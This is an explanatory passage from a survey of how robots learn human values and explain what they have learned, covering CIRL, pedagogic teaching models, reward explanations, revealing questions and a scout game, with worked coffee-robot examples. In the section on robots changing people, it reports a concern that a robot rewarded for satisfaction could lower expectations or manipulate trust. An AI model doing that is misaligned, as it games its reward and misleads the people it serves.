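The robot can also be active in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine one that asks what the button with the steam symbol does, or tries making coffee under guidance even if the first cups are undrinkable. It may not need to ask anything aloud. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a robot that chooses how to behave while its partner, who may make mistakes, responds to it. The paper shows that the robot can learn the shared reward efficiently when its behaviour strongly affects what happens next. For example, the coffee robot could move the laptop off the table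 before some of L's trips. It would then see L's trips both with and without the laptop there, which it needs to distinguish L from T, who doesn't care about time.

The best solution to a CIRL game assumes that the two players can agree on a joint strategy before the person learns their weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow such a strategy.

### Actions chosen to inform

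*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) replaces the prior agreement with a model of how people teach one another. The person is pedagogic, taking into account what the robot will learn from each action, and the robot is pragmatic, interpreting each action on the assumption that the person does this. Similarly, someone who hears "some of the guests have arrived" concludes that others haven't, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

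In the model, a noisily rational person rates each possible action by how well the team can expect to do afterwards, given what the robot will then believe. The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule as before, using these ratings to work out how likely the action was under each goal the person might have. Because the ratings and the robot's interpretation of the action depend on each other, the program solves for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

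Their test case, ChefWorld, is a simulated kitchen in which a person and a robot prepare a meal and the person doesn't say which. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. In one example, the person wants soup, the robot wrongly believes they want salad, and the person waits on the second turn. A robot that uses standard IRL assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it never works out that the recipe is soup. The pragmatic robot sees the same action but reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

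With four possible recipes and a robot that starts with no preference among them, the calculated chances of cooking the right meal were:

| How rational the person is | Standard IRL | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The cooking results come from calculations without human participants, in which the person behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts. The table therefore shows how much a pair can gain from understanding each other perfectly, which is an upper limit for a robot working with real people.

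A person and a robot can also reach mutual understanding through more than one convention. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to get a blue or a red object. If the person and the robot both expect the blue button to mean the red object, that works as well as the obvious pairing. People tend to converge on the obvious pairing, but a robot that computes its interpretation from the equations has no such tendency.

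### When the robot expects teaching and gets none

A robot that interprets behaviour as teaching learns much more from it if the person really is teaching. Yuan and colleagues' scouts assume that their user is. But a person may not be teaching. Someone who doesn't mind walking on the grass will still take the pavement half the time, and a robot that expects a teacher will then be certain, wrongly, that the grass is forbidden. The opposite mistake is to take a real teacher's behaviour at face value, which leaves the robot only two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden when it is.

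Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake is never the cheaper one, whatever the task, as long as the person and robot share a payoff. The four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, though neighbours can tie:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot takes their behaviour at face value.
3. The person simply acts, and the robot takes their behaviour at face value.
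4. The person simply acts, and the robot expects teaching.

The proof has three steps. When the person teaches, a robot that expects teaching models the person correctly, so it does at least as well as one that doesn't. When the robot takes behaviour at face value, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because teaching means choosing actions that help that robot. When the person simply acts, a robot that takes behaviour at face value models the person correctly, so it does at least as well as one that expects teaching.

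The data from the 60 people only partly fit the theory. Milli and Dragan ran both kinds of robot learner on the recorded routes and counted how often each picked the right one of the eight possible colour rules. As the theory predicts, a robot that expected teaching from people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than one that took real teachers at face value. But when people were trying to teach, the robot that took their behaviour at face value also did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, although this difference wasn't significant.

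One reason is that some people who try to teach don't manage to, or do it only some of the time. The teaching model fit only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the plain model did. In simulations with this mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so the teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

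A mixed model of people predicted the teachers' moves far better, but it didn't improve the robot's guesses about the colours. A model can get better at predicting moves that would reveal the rule anyway while getting worse at the ambiguous moves that the robot most needs to interpret. Milli and Dragan suggest making simpler robots that people find easier to teach. However, their task had only eight possible answers and no back-and-forth, so a robot that could check its interpretation as it went might still benefit from assuming that people are teaching it.

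### When the person is wrong about the robot

A person who teaches carefully can still mislead a robot if they are wrong about what it can do. In an example from *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), someone asks a household robot for tea. The nearest leaves, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor, and a robot that took the request literally would use them. The person also tells the robot to fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, not knowing that it can't climb ladders.

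The robot can't follow the instructions because it can't climb, but it can use them to learn about the goal. It can simulate them in the world as the person imagines it, where it can climb, and see what would be true at the end. The tea would be made from good leaves, and the ladder would stand beside the cupboard. The person's real goal must be part of that outcome, so the robot asks which parts matter and then finds its own way to achieve them. Just asking "Is tea all you want?" would fail, because people don't mention requirements they can't imagine being violated, such as that tea should contain water.

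To do this, the robot needs to know what the person believes about it. Otherwise, it might conclude that the person likes having a ladder in the kitchen. The coffee robot could make a similar mistake. If L thinks the arm can't reach round the laptop, L might guide it along path A as the best it can manage, and the robot would conclude that N is indifferent to laptops.

In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), the same two researchers argue that such mistakes undermine the idea of a single true reward function. In their example, a supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up which is which. No reward function can both look right to the supervisor and make the robot press the correct switch. They conclude that the robot should try to work out what the person expected to happen, and either bring that about or recognize that it can't.

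The example depends on the supervisor rewarding switch presses. If the supervisor could reward the safe state instead, the robot would know which switch led there and would press it. This is a reason to learn weights on outcomes, such as how close a cup comes to a laptop, rather than on particular movements. Learning outcome weights doesn't fully solve the problem, because the robot still has to infer them from behaviour shaped by the person's mistaken beliefs.

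### When the person has to guess what the robot believes

In Fisac and colleagues' model, the person can tell what the robot currently believes, apart from some noise. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) drops this assumption. Its simulated person has to estimate the robot's belief from what the robot does.

The person keeps 100 guesses at what the robot might believe. After each exchange, the program updates every guess as the robot would have updated its own belief. It then gives more weight to the guesses that best explain the robot's next action and redraws the set, duplicating good guesses and dropping poor ones. This is a particle filter, which engineers also use to track things they can't observe directly. The person then takes the estimated belief into account when choosing actions.

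Li and colleagues compared this method with three earlier ones in a version of ChefWorld and in a grid where the two players collect rewards. One of the earlier methods treats the person as perfectly rational, and another allows for mistakes but leaves out the person's guesses about the robot. With the new method, the robot became most confident of the person's true preference, and the pair earned the most reward in the larger kitchens.

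Li and colleagues also varied how rational the simulated person was. At a β of 0.5, the person acted so randomly that neither player got a stable idea of the other's belief. At 1, 5 and 10, the person's estimate came to match the robot's belief after about 260, 140 and 80 steps, respectively. But the robot ended up more confident of the person's true values at 5 than at 10. They infer that very rational people are worse at teaching through their actions. The result also shows that the person can know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong. To correct it, the person also has to do something that the robot would not expect from anyone with different values.

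Each result is an average of only ten runs, and the simulated people follow the method's own formula. A real person who kept misjudging the robot's belief would also still mislead it, because the robot can't observe the person's estimate and uses its actual belief instead, as if the estimate were correct.

### When the robot changes the person

All the models above give the person fixed values and let only the robot's knowledge change. Tsoi and colleagues, in a paper for a 2026 conference on multi-agent systems (AAMAS), object that this makes the robot a "passive recipient of human guidance", even though its behaviour constantly changes what the person expects of it. They want the robot to track the person's trust, expectations and comfort alongside the physical task. Its reward would combine progress on the task with the person's satisfaction. Such a robot might slow down or explain its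 movements to win back lost trust.

The paper is a proposal, and its one experiment tests only a small part of it. Students took turns driving and watching a four-legged Spot robot. The researchers told each driver to steer it either competently or incompetently, and the observers didn't know which. The instructions correlated strongly with how competent the robot seemed, at 0.69 for observers and 0.78 for drivers. So the way a robot moves affects what people think of its ability. A person steered the robot throughout, and it didn't estimate anyone's trust or try to change it.

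Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that a robot able to raise someone's trust for good reasons can also do so for bad ones. A robot rewarded for a person's satisfaction might find it easier to lower their expectations than to carry the coffee well. They argue that people will be safer if designers model this influence openly, because designers can then limit it, for example by restricting how fast the robot may change someone's trust. They haven't yet tested such limits. In CIRL, by contrast, the robot can't raise its score by changing what the person values, because the reward weights stay fixed throughout the game.

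### What the teacher thinks the robot has learned

The teachers in the Simon experiment misjudged how much the robot knew. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, August 2026) looks for the causes of such mistakes. It proposes a scale with four main positions for how closely a robot's learning follows the teaching. At the lowest, the robot never updates what it knows. At the next three, in order, it updates once after the whole session, after each episode or part of a task, and continuously at every step. Some robots combine several of these.

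The review selected the 20 papers that met its criteria from a reference list of 195 papers on robots that learn from people. It placed each robot on the scale twice, once by when the robot updated and once by when the teacher could see that it had. Where the two placements differ, the teacher is likely to misunderstand what the robot knows.

In some studies, the robot learned nothing, but its scripted gaze and movement convinced teachers that it was following. They exaggerated their actions, adjusted their timing and changed their demonstrations in response. When robots learned only after the session ended, teachers couldn't see what was missing from their demonstrations and tended to repeat themselves. In one study of this kind, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, though it still learned nothing until the end. People placed more importance on showing it varied examples,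 and the results were better.

Dallas and colleagues ran no new experiment and don't claim to have reviewed the field systematically. The 20 studies differ in their tasks, robots and learning methods as well as in when the robot updated, so the scale can't show that timing caused the differences. In three of the studies, the robot learned continuously during the task and also took feedback from the teacher, but no robot relied on continuous updates alone. The studies with scripted robots are still good evidence that teachers respond to how a robot behaves, whatever it is learning.

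This matters because the best thing to show a robot depends on what it already believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a CIRL game always has a best pair of strategies in which both players use only the current scene and the robot's belief, and the person also uses their knowledge of the weights. In the coffee example, L might have time to show the robot one trip. The table gives the robot's belief in L's weights after that trip, if the belief starts at 0.50 and the robot takes the trip at face value.

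| L shows the robot | If it can't tell L from N | If it can't tell L from T |
|---|---|---|
| Path B, past the laptop | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| The short path, with no laptop on the table | 0.50 | 0.59 |

L can't always tell which trip is needed by watching the robot work. On the table with the laptop, the robot takes path B whether it has correctly learned L's weights or settled on T's. L sees the same careful trip either way and, unless the robot shows its belief in some other way, could reasonably decide there is nothing left to teach.

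## What can a robot explain, and how does that feed back into learning?

After the careful trip past the laptop, L couldn't tell whether the robot had learned L's weights or T's. Suppose the robot thinks the two equally likely, has been planning with T's, and tells L, "I'm assuming you don't mind how long a trip takes." L is in a hurry, so L recognizes the mistake and corrects it by moving the laptop and carrying the next few cups straight across the table. Three such trips raise the robot's belief in L's weights from 0.50 to 0.76. Without the explanation, L would have had no reason to make those trips.

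The robot learns something and shows the person what it has learned. The person finds the error and gives the robot evidence to correct it. This loop can fail at any step. The person might miss the message, misread it, or see the error but have no way to correct it.

A robot's actions reveal some of what it has learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) calls this implicit communication and contrasts it with explicit signals, such as a sentence or a display, that designers build to summarize the robot's learning. In passive alignment, both kinds affect when and how a person steps in. For example, L sees the cup heading for the laptop and pushes the arm. If the arm keeps pushing back, L can infer that the robot still doesn't understand the task. But if L relies on the robot's behaviour, L learns of the mistake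 only when the robot makes it, and has to keep watching until then. A doctoral thesis proposal at Carnegie Mellon University criticizes current methods more generally for requiring the person to supervise constantly and to understand perfectly where the robot is misaligned. It proposes that designers aim for a robot that understands the task, and that communicates and asks for feedback in the way the person prefers.

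In active alignment, the robot learns from L's answers, and L can also learn about the robot from its questions. If the robot asks L to choose between path A, which runs close to the laptop, and path B, which avoids it, L can guess that the robot doesn't yet know how much the laptop matters. If both paths avoid the laptop, L can guess that the robot has already settled this. These conclusions can be wrong, and L will draw them even if the designers didn't anticipate them.

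### Reporting the weights

The most direct way to explain learned values is to print the weights. For T's weights, the display would read "time 0, closeness −2", and L would see the problem at once. But weights are easy to misread because only their ratio matters. A robot that reported −0.32 for time and −0.95 for closeness would have learned L's values perfectly, yet L might think it had underestimated both. The robot can avoid this confusion by stating a rate of exchange, such as "I will accept up to three extra units of time to avoid one unit of closeness."

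Either form fits in a sentence when the reward has two features, but with 20 the person has to keep a table in mind. Research on reward explanations has concentrated on this difficulty. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) named the two-way version of value alignment, in which the robot infers the person's goals and also gives the person direct feedback about what it has inferred. Sanneman's (2023) doctoral thesis of the same title tested a broad range of ways to explain a reward function to people. The experiments varied the number of reward features, the number of tasks the person was doing when the explanation arrived, and the number of robots sharing the work.

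Together, the results suggest a trade-off between giving direct, complete information about the reward and limiting the person's workload. Explanations that replaced details with simpler abstractions were a promising compromise. In the coffee scene, "I keep drinks away from electronics" could stand in for separate weights on the laptop, the phone and the speaker. Sanneman also found that the right abstraction depends on the domain, the situation and the person. The electronics abstraction would hide an error if L worried about the laptop but not the speaker.

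People also rated settings with more robots more favourably. Sanneman suggests that several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than fewer robots with complicated ones.

To judge whether an explanation has worked, a researcher must measure how well the person's understanding matches the robot's. Sanneman proposed four measures that work without direct access to the person's true reward function, and tested them in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for a few quantities that underlie many measurements, found two. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's. Policy alignment is how similar their choices of action are, given a particular reward function. L could know the robot's weights exactly and still fail to work out which path they lead to in a cluttered kitchen, or could predict every trip past the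 laptop without knowing how the robot weighs time. A researcher who tests only one kind of alignment could easily call an explanation a success when the person lacks the other. Studies of this kind seem to be rare. McKinlay and colleagues' review points to only two in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess its alignment, and one of them is Sanneman and Shah's.

A person can also test a stated reward function without understanding all of it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud et al., 2023) describes a program that learns a reward from ranked paths and builds tests from the same paths. The program explains its learned reward, and a tester signals whether the explanation passes. If it fails, the program offers alternative explanations and uses the tester's reactions to repair the reward. The paper reports that this worked in five domains. The tester only has to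 recognize a bad explanation, which is easier than writing a good reward function. However, tests built from the recorded paths can't expose errors about situations that none of those paths contain.

### Choosing examples that give the weights away

A robot can show its values through its behaviour instead of describing them. Habibian and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Sandy Huang and colleagues in which a self-driving car that has learned how aggressively to drive picks scenes and manoeuvres that make its driving style clear. An aggressive car might play videos of itself merging directly in front of another car. Researchers call this machine teaching, in which the robot already has the answer and selects examples so that the person will infer it.

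How much a person learns from a robot's explanation depends mostly on which behavior the robot chooses to show. Suppose the robot has settled on T's weights and wants L to know. L starts out thinking it equally likely that the robot has L's weights, and interprets its choices with the noisily rational formula. L learns nothing from another trip along path B past the laptop, because a robot with either set of weights would take it. On an empty table, a robot with T's weights has no preference between a trip that takes 1 unit of time and one that takes 5, so it can take the slower one without misrepresenting its weights. A robot with L's weights would do that less than 2% of the time. Seeing one such trip raises L's belief that the robot has T's weights from 0.50 to 0.97.

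An extreme example works well here because L is considering only two possibilities. If L considered more, the same trip could have other explanations, such as the robot avoiding a wet patch. Habibian and colleagues make this point about the car in the merging videos, which one viewer will conclude is aggressive and another will conclude just likes changing lanes. They cite work by Lee and colleagues that tries to prevent such misreadings by starting with simple behaviour, such as driving fast, and building up to weaving through traffic.

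Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, tested whether people teach a robot better when they see examples of what it has learned. Twenty-six staff and students at Monash University used a laptop to teach a simulated robot to reach a goal from any square of a grid. Each demonstration had a move limit. Participants were to steer to the preferred goal if they could reach it within the limit, and otherwise to a less preferred one. One move in five went sideways at random. After every five demonstrations, the program fitted a reward function with maximum-entropy IRL, worked out the robot's move in every square, and showed the participant the percentage of squares from which the robot would reach a goal.

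One group also watched five animated trips by the robot after each set of demonstrations. The program chose the trips to roughly match the robot's success rate over the whole grid, rounding the number of failures up. The other group saw such trips only after it had finished teaching. Teaching ended once the percentage passed 95 or after ten sets, though anyone could choose to continue.

Every participant who saw the example trips brought the robot to 100%. In the other group, six people used all ten sets, and four of them never reached 100%. The group that saw the trips also needed significantly fewer demonstrations. At the start and end of teaching, the researchers asked everyone to predict the robot's next move from five random squares and its final destination from five more.

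| Average correct predictions out of 5 | Percentage only | Percentage and example trips |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first set | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| Next move, at the end | 3.31 | 4.00 |
| Destination, after the first set | 1.90 | 3.30 |
| Destination, at the end | 3.90 | 4.80 |

All four differences were significant, although the destination results exclude six people because of a data-processing error. The participants' comments suggest why the examples helped. One participant without examples "saw no change" in the percentage and gave up. Another, who had examples, said the feedback had helped them see how to approach the task, because the robot was "not going to learn from one side".

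People who saw the examples rated their understanding of the robot, their teaching, their satisfaction and the mental demand of the task about the same as the other group did. A researcher relying on the survey alone would have concluded that the explanations had no effect. However, the survey could have missed a modest difference, because the groups were small and each person experienced only one version.

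The experiment is better evidence about covering a map than about conveying a trade-off, because the percentage counted a trip to either goal as a success. A robot that always went to the less preferred goal could have scored 100%. Most participants also rated their experience with robotics at or above the middle of the scale.

The choice of examples seems to matter as much as having them. Gu and colleagues report that Sena and Howard (2020) found that watching the robot's attempts improved teaching only when the attempts showed how far its learning generalized. Attempts from places the person had already taught, or had picked themselves, made no significant difference. Likewise, L can learn more from watching the coffee robot cross an empty table, where its behavior is new to L and possibly mistaken, than from watching it replay path B past the laptop, which L has just shown it.

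### The plan and its trade-offs

Robots more often explain a plan than a set of values, because the person usually wants to know what is about to happen. The coffee robot might say, "I'm taking the long way round because it keeps the cup away from your laptop." L can check this quickly, since the only question is whether L wants this trip. But L learns much less from it than from the weights. A robot with a weight of −3 on closeness, one with −1.1, and one with T's weights could all honestly give this explanation. L can conclude only that the robot would rather spend one more unit of time than pass one unit closer.

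A robot's explanation can reveal more of its values if it includes when the robot would choose a different path. With L's weights, it would switch to the short path if the detour took more than 3 extra units of time. With a weight of −1.1 on closeness, it would switch at 1.1, and with T's weights it never would. Hearing "I'd go this way however long it took" would alert L to the mismatch even on a day when path B was the right choice. A 2021 system that Gu and colleagues describe does something similar visually. It uses augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the person's view of the room, to draw the robot's path with and without one thing the robot has learned, so the teacher can see what that lesson changed.

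A person can also reply to an explanation given in words. Habibian and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Hayes and Shah in which a person asks a robot when it inspects a part. The robot searches its policy for the states where it does so, finds what they have in common, and fills in a sentence template to answer that it inspects a part when the part is the wrong size or shape. A 2023 system by Brawer and colleagues lets the person reply that the robot shouldn't inspect parts based on size, and the robot temporarily changes its behaviour. However, the robot can only discuss conditions for which its designers have supplied words.

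The scouts in Yuan and colleagues' game also explain the plans they propose. Such explanations can also increase trust. Habibian and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhu and Williams in which robots could build trust by explaining their decisions before acting. Greater trust is useful only if the explanation is true and the plan is good. Trust can even slow the robot's learning, because a trusting person's acceptance of a plan is weak evidence of what they value.

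### What the robot is unsure of

A person who knows the robot's weights still has to search them for mistakes, and the robot can shorten that search by reporting which weights it is uncertain about. The coffee robot might say that it is sure L dislikes waiting but doesn't know whether the laptop matters, so L knows to give a demonstration involving the laptop. Merker and colleagues tested explanations of this kind on a real robot arm.

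A robot can be confident and wrong, and reporting its uncertainty may not reveal those errors. L once hurried through some demonstrations without attending to the laptop, which left the robot 97% sure that it was working for N, who doesn't care about laptops. That robot would have almost no uncertainty to report. If it stated the values it had learned instead ("You don't mind cups near the laptop"), L would object immediately. A robot that learns in the usual way will have both gaps and errors in its knowledge. Reporting its uncertainty helps people fill the gaps, and stating its beliefs helps them find the errors.

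Many robots estimate their uncertainty by training several copies of a model from different random starting points and measuring how much the copies disagree. Copies trained on the same misleading demonstrations can all agree on the wrong answer, so this method can miss the error.

### Words, screens, motion and touch

The same content can reach a person through several channels, but most of the work that Habibian and colleagues review on explaining what a robot has learned uses a computer screen. Screens are cheap and can show a lot of detail, but they flatten three-dimensional movement and draw the person's eyes away from the robot. Augmented reality shows the planned path in the room itself. In a 2020 comparison by Diehl and colleagues, people preferred augmented reality to a screen but misjudged simulated movements equally often with both.

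A robot can use speech to reach someone who is looking elsewhere. Struckmeier and colleagues found in 2019 that people identified errors in a robot's policy more accurately after short, focused remarks than after longer explanations. Lights may be enough for simple messages. Tang and colleagues wrapped a robot arm in an LED skin that displays the arm's status and intentions, which allows one person to teach and supervise several robots.

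A robot can also communicate by changing how it moves. An arm that exaggerates its reach towards one cup and away from the next makes its target clear earlier, and a robot that repeatedly starts to lift a heavy box shows that it can't lift it. These movements need no extra equipment, but they take time, and the coffee robot would have trouble expressing "I don't mind delays" with a gesture.

Touch works well for alerts and forces. Mullen and colleagues built a wristband that vibrates when the robot is unsure what to do next. Another team wrapped inflatable pouches around the joints of a robot arm. When the robot is unsure how to move a joint, the pouch there swells under the hand of the person guiding it. Habibian and colleagues recommend vision for continuous information, such as a path, and touch or sound for occasional warnings. They also cite evidence that badly combined channels confuse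 people and can lower their trust.

Habibian and colleagues had 12 people teach a real robot arm to assemble a small chair. The robot started with a poor estimate of where to pick up the legs and where to insert them, and participants corrected it by moving the arm. Each person did the task under three conditions, in an order that varied between people. In the first, they saw only the robot's movements. In the second, a monitor also showed the points the robot planned to reach, with green spheres where it was confident and red ones where it wasn't. In the third, a headset displayed the points in the workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed when the robot approached a point it was unsure about.

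When people saw only the robot's movements, they misread what it was doing 35% of the time. In one case, the arm was moving towards the left-most chair leg and the participant "corrected" it towards the right-most, so the robot received a correction for a task it wasn't attempting. With either display, participants always knew which leg the robot was after. The robots with displays also ended up placing the parts more accurately (p < 0.05 for the monitor and p < 0.001 for the headset and wristband).

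The headset and wristband led to the smallest errors, but people gave the monitor the highest preference scores. Several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, although one complained that the monitor made them look away from the robot. People trusted the robot significantly more with the monitor than without a display, but the gain in trust with the headset wasn't significant.

Both displays showed the plan and the uncertainty together, so the study can't separate their effects. In this task, knowing the plan may have accounted for most of the benefit, because a person can't usefully correct a movement without knowing where it was going. The robot also learned movements directly rather than weights in a reward function. The lesson for value learning is that a sincere, skilful correction can still mislead the robot if the person has mistaken its purpose. A robot that inferred weights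 from the push towards the wrong chair leg would have learned the wrong thing about what the person wants.

### Questions that show what the robot believes

A robot can use its questions to explain what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that has learned to stack dishes and is unsure only how high to carry them. If the robot chose its questions by information gain, the expected reduction in its uncertainty, it might show the person one path that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The robot would learn a lot about height from the answer, but the person would think it had forgotten how to stack.

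A question can also have the opposite problem. Suppose both paths stack the dishes and move up and down along the way, one starting low and the other high. The person can see that the robot knows about stacking and is unsure about height, but the answer teaches the robot nothing because both paths have the same average height.

The method needs a model of what people infer from questions. First, the robot condenses its belief into a short summary, z. For every set of weights it still considers possible, it works out the best path, and it records the average and the spread (the standard deviation) of each feature over these paths. The model then assumes that the person expects questions that look like the robot's summary:

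P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(average and spread of the features in the question) − z‖²)

The double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers, so a question is more probable the closer its options are to what the robot would really do. The person applies Bayes' rule to the last k questions to form a belief about z. Finally, the robot scores each question it could ask:

score = information gain + λ × (the person's belief in the robot's true z)

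The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood. At 0, it tries only to learn, and at a very large value, it tries only to show what it knows.

In the coffee example, the robot assigns equal probability to L and N. Path B is best under L's weights. Under N's weights, path A ties for best with path D, which goes over the laptop, and we assume the robot picks A. Path A has time 1 and closeness 1, and path B has time 2 and closeness 0, so time averages 1.5 and closeness averages 0.5, each with a spread of 0.5. The table compares the four questions from before, using the exponential in place of the person's belief to keep the calculations short.

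| Question | Information gain (bits) | Match with what the robot believes | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| D or C | 0.66 | 0.37 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| B or C | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| B or B | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

L's choice between path D, directly over the laptop, and path C, the very long detour, would teach the robot the most. But L would see two paths that the robot would never take and wonder whether it had learned anything. At λ = 1, the robot instead asks about A and B, the two trips it is considering. When λ is below about 0.57, it asks about D and C.

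Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot with this score shifts towards questions that reveal what it has learned, if the person's preferences stay fixed and their answers are consistent with them. Each answer leaves less to find out, so the information gain shrinks towards zero and the second term increasingly determines which question the robot asks. This also addresses a weakness of using information gain alone, which can lead the robot to offer a person two bad options just as its estimate becomes accurate.

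They first tested whether people could infer what a robot had learned from its questions. Fifty people recruited online watched videos of a robot arm asking questions, three at a time, and rated how sure the robot seemed about its height, its distance from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. The robot had chosen its questions only to reveal what it had learned. Participants correctly rated it as less sure about the features it hadn't learned (p < 0.001). Another 50 people understood questions that varied two features together about as well as questions that varied one at a time.

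In simulations with 100 artificial users, the robot with the combined score learned as quickly as one that used information gain alone, and its users understood it as well as those of a robot that asked only revealing questions. Users learned no more about the robot from questions chosen only for information gain than from random questions, and the robot learned no more from purely revealing questions than from random ones. However, the artificial users interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so studies with real people are the better test.

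Ten people then taught a real Fetch arm three tasks: stacking dishes, marking a target and sorting objects onto shelves. They taught each task once with information gain alone and once with the combined score, without knowing which method was in use. The robot asked eight questions each time, and participants could choose either path or answer "I don't know". They rated the combined method's questions as easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on the uncertain parts of the task (p < 0.01 for each). When the robot played back what it had learned, their judgments did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.233). This result from ten people makes a large loss of learning unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

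The second study tested whether the better understanding was useful by giving ten other people two altered tasks. In the sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, though it could still learn which shelf to use and whether to place the cup at the front or back. After 12 questions, participants rated how well the robot had learned each preference. With the information-gain questions, they were unsure about all three, including the two it had learned. With the combined score, the same people correctly saw that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. The two sets of ratings differed significantly for all three preferences (p < 0.001).

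In the stacking task, participants could stop at any point and declare the robot ready to work alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. When the robot chose questions by information gain alone, people were never confident enough to stop, so they answered all 12. With the combined score, they stopped after about six. The robot learned at about the same speed either way, so the combined score saved questions by helping people notice that the robot had finished learning. Simon's teachers, by contrast, kept teaching after Simon had finished learning.

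This is good evidence that the choice of questions affects what people believe about a robot, at least in short sessions with two or three preferences. Some participants found the questions confusing because one path got the height wrong and the other got the stacking wrong, and they didn't know which to judge. The researchers had expected people to pick whichever mattered more to them, and now suspect that a robot should vary one preference at a time when it asks a question.

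The sorting task also left participants unable to correct an error they could see. The robot hadn't learned which cup to pick up, and none of the available answers would have taught it. The study was designed that way, but the same problem can arise unintentionally. Suppose the coffee robot becomes wrongly certain that L doesn't mind waiting, and shows L two slow trips that both avoid the laptop. L can see the error, but can only choose one of the trips or say "I don't know", and none of these answers means "hurry up". L needs another way to reply, such as pushing the arm, demonstrating a trip or telling the robot that it has misunderstood.

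## What happened when robots explained their plans while learning a person's values?

In the Scout Exploration Game, three simulated robots propose plans, explain them, and learn what a person values from the person's responses. Yuan and colleagues built the game to test whether explanations make people better teachers, and whether people can tell from the explanations what the robots have learned. They call their goal bidirectional value alignment because the robots have to estimate the person's weights and the person has to work out the robots' current estimates. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* had proposed a similar exchange the year before, but its experiment with people was still being planned.

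### One commander, three scouts

The player commands three scouts, who have to find a safe path across a 20-by-20-tile board, from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the upper left. Nobody knows what a tile holds until a scout gets close to it. On the way, the scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious circuits that may be bombs, exploring tiles, and collecting gold bricks. These goals can conflict, since stopping to collect bricks, for example, takes time.

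The commander's screen shows percentages that add up to 100, one for each of the four goals. These are the commander's values for that game, and the scouts can't see them. Yuan and colleagues wrote seven missions. Four have one dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and in one, every goal matters except the gold. The scouts start every game with an estimate of 25% for each goal.

In each round, each of the three scouts proposes a route, which the commander accepts or rejects. The scouts then update their weights and move. A scout follows an accepted route as far as the map allows. After a rejection, it replans with the updated weights and moves without asking again. If the scouts could keep proposing routes until the commander accepted one, the commander could steer them by rejecting all the others, and they would never need to learn the values.

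Yuan and colleagues estimate that the game could unfold in about 10¹²⁶ ways from the scouts' side, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. The scouts can't consider every plan, so they choose a manageable set of candidates, each with one route per scout. To score a plan, they generate many possible versions of the hidden tiles, simulate how far the plan would advance each goal by the end of the game, and average the results. These averages are the plan's features. The score is the weighted sum of the features, as in the coffee example, except that no weight is negative.

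### Learning from a yes or a no

The scouts assume that the commander is noisily rational and compares the plans that include a proposed route with the plans that leave it out:

P(accept) = exp(β · w · φ(with)) / [exp(β · w · φ(with)) + exp(β · w · φ(without))]

w is the list of weights. φ(with) gives the feature totals over all candidate plans that include the route, and φ(without) gives the totals over those that don't. The scouts treat the answers to the three proposals as independent.

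After each answer, the program moves the weights in the direction that makes the answer more probable:

change in weights = η × β × (answer − P(accept)) × (φ(with) − φ(without))

The answer is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and η sets the size of the step. If necessary, the program then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.

Suppose a single scout weights two goals, time and bombs, at 0.5 each, while the commander's true weights are 0.2 on time and 0.8 on bombs. The scout proposes a quick route that skips a suspicious circuit. Suppose also that φ(with) is 1 for time and 0 for bombs, and φ(without) is 0 for time and 1 for bombs. The scout thinks the commander is equally likely to say yes or no, and the commander says no. With β at 1 and η at 0.2, the scout's weight on time falls by 0.1 to 0.4, and its weight on bombs rises by 0.1 to 0.6.

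The weights change more when the answer is more surprising. If the scout had put the chance of a yes at only 10%, the same rejection would have moved each weight by just 0.02. Scouts propose what they think the commander wants, so a rejection should usually teach them more than an acceptance.

This is similar to how the Berkeley arm learned from pushes, but a rejection is less informative because it only shows that the commander would rather the scout did something else, without the direction that a push gives.

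### Assuming that the commander is teaching

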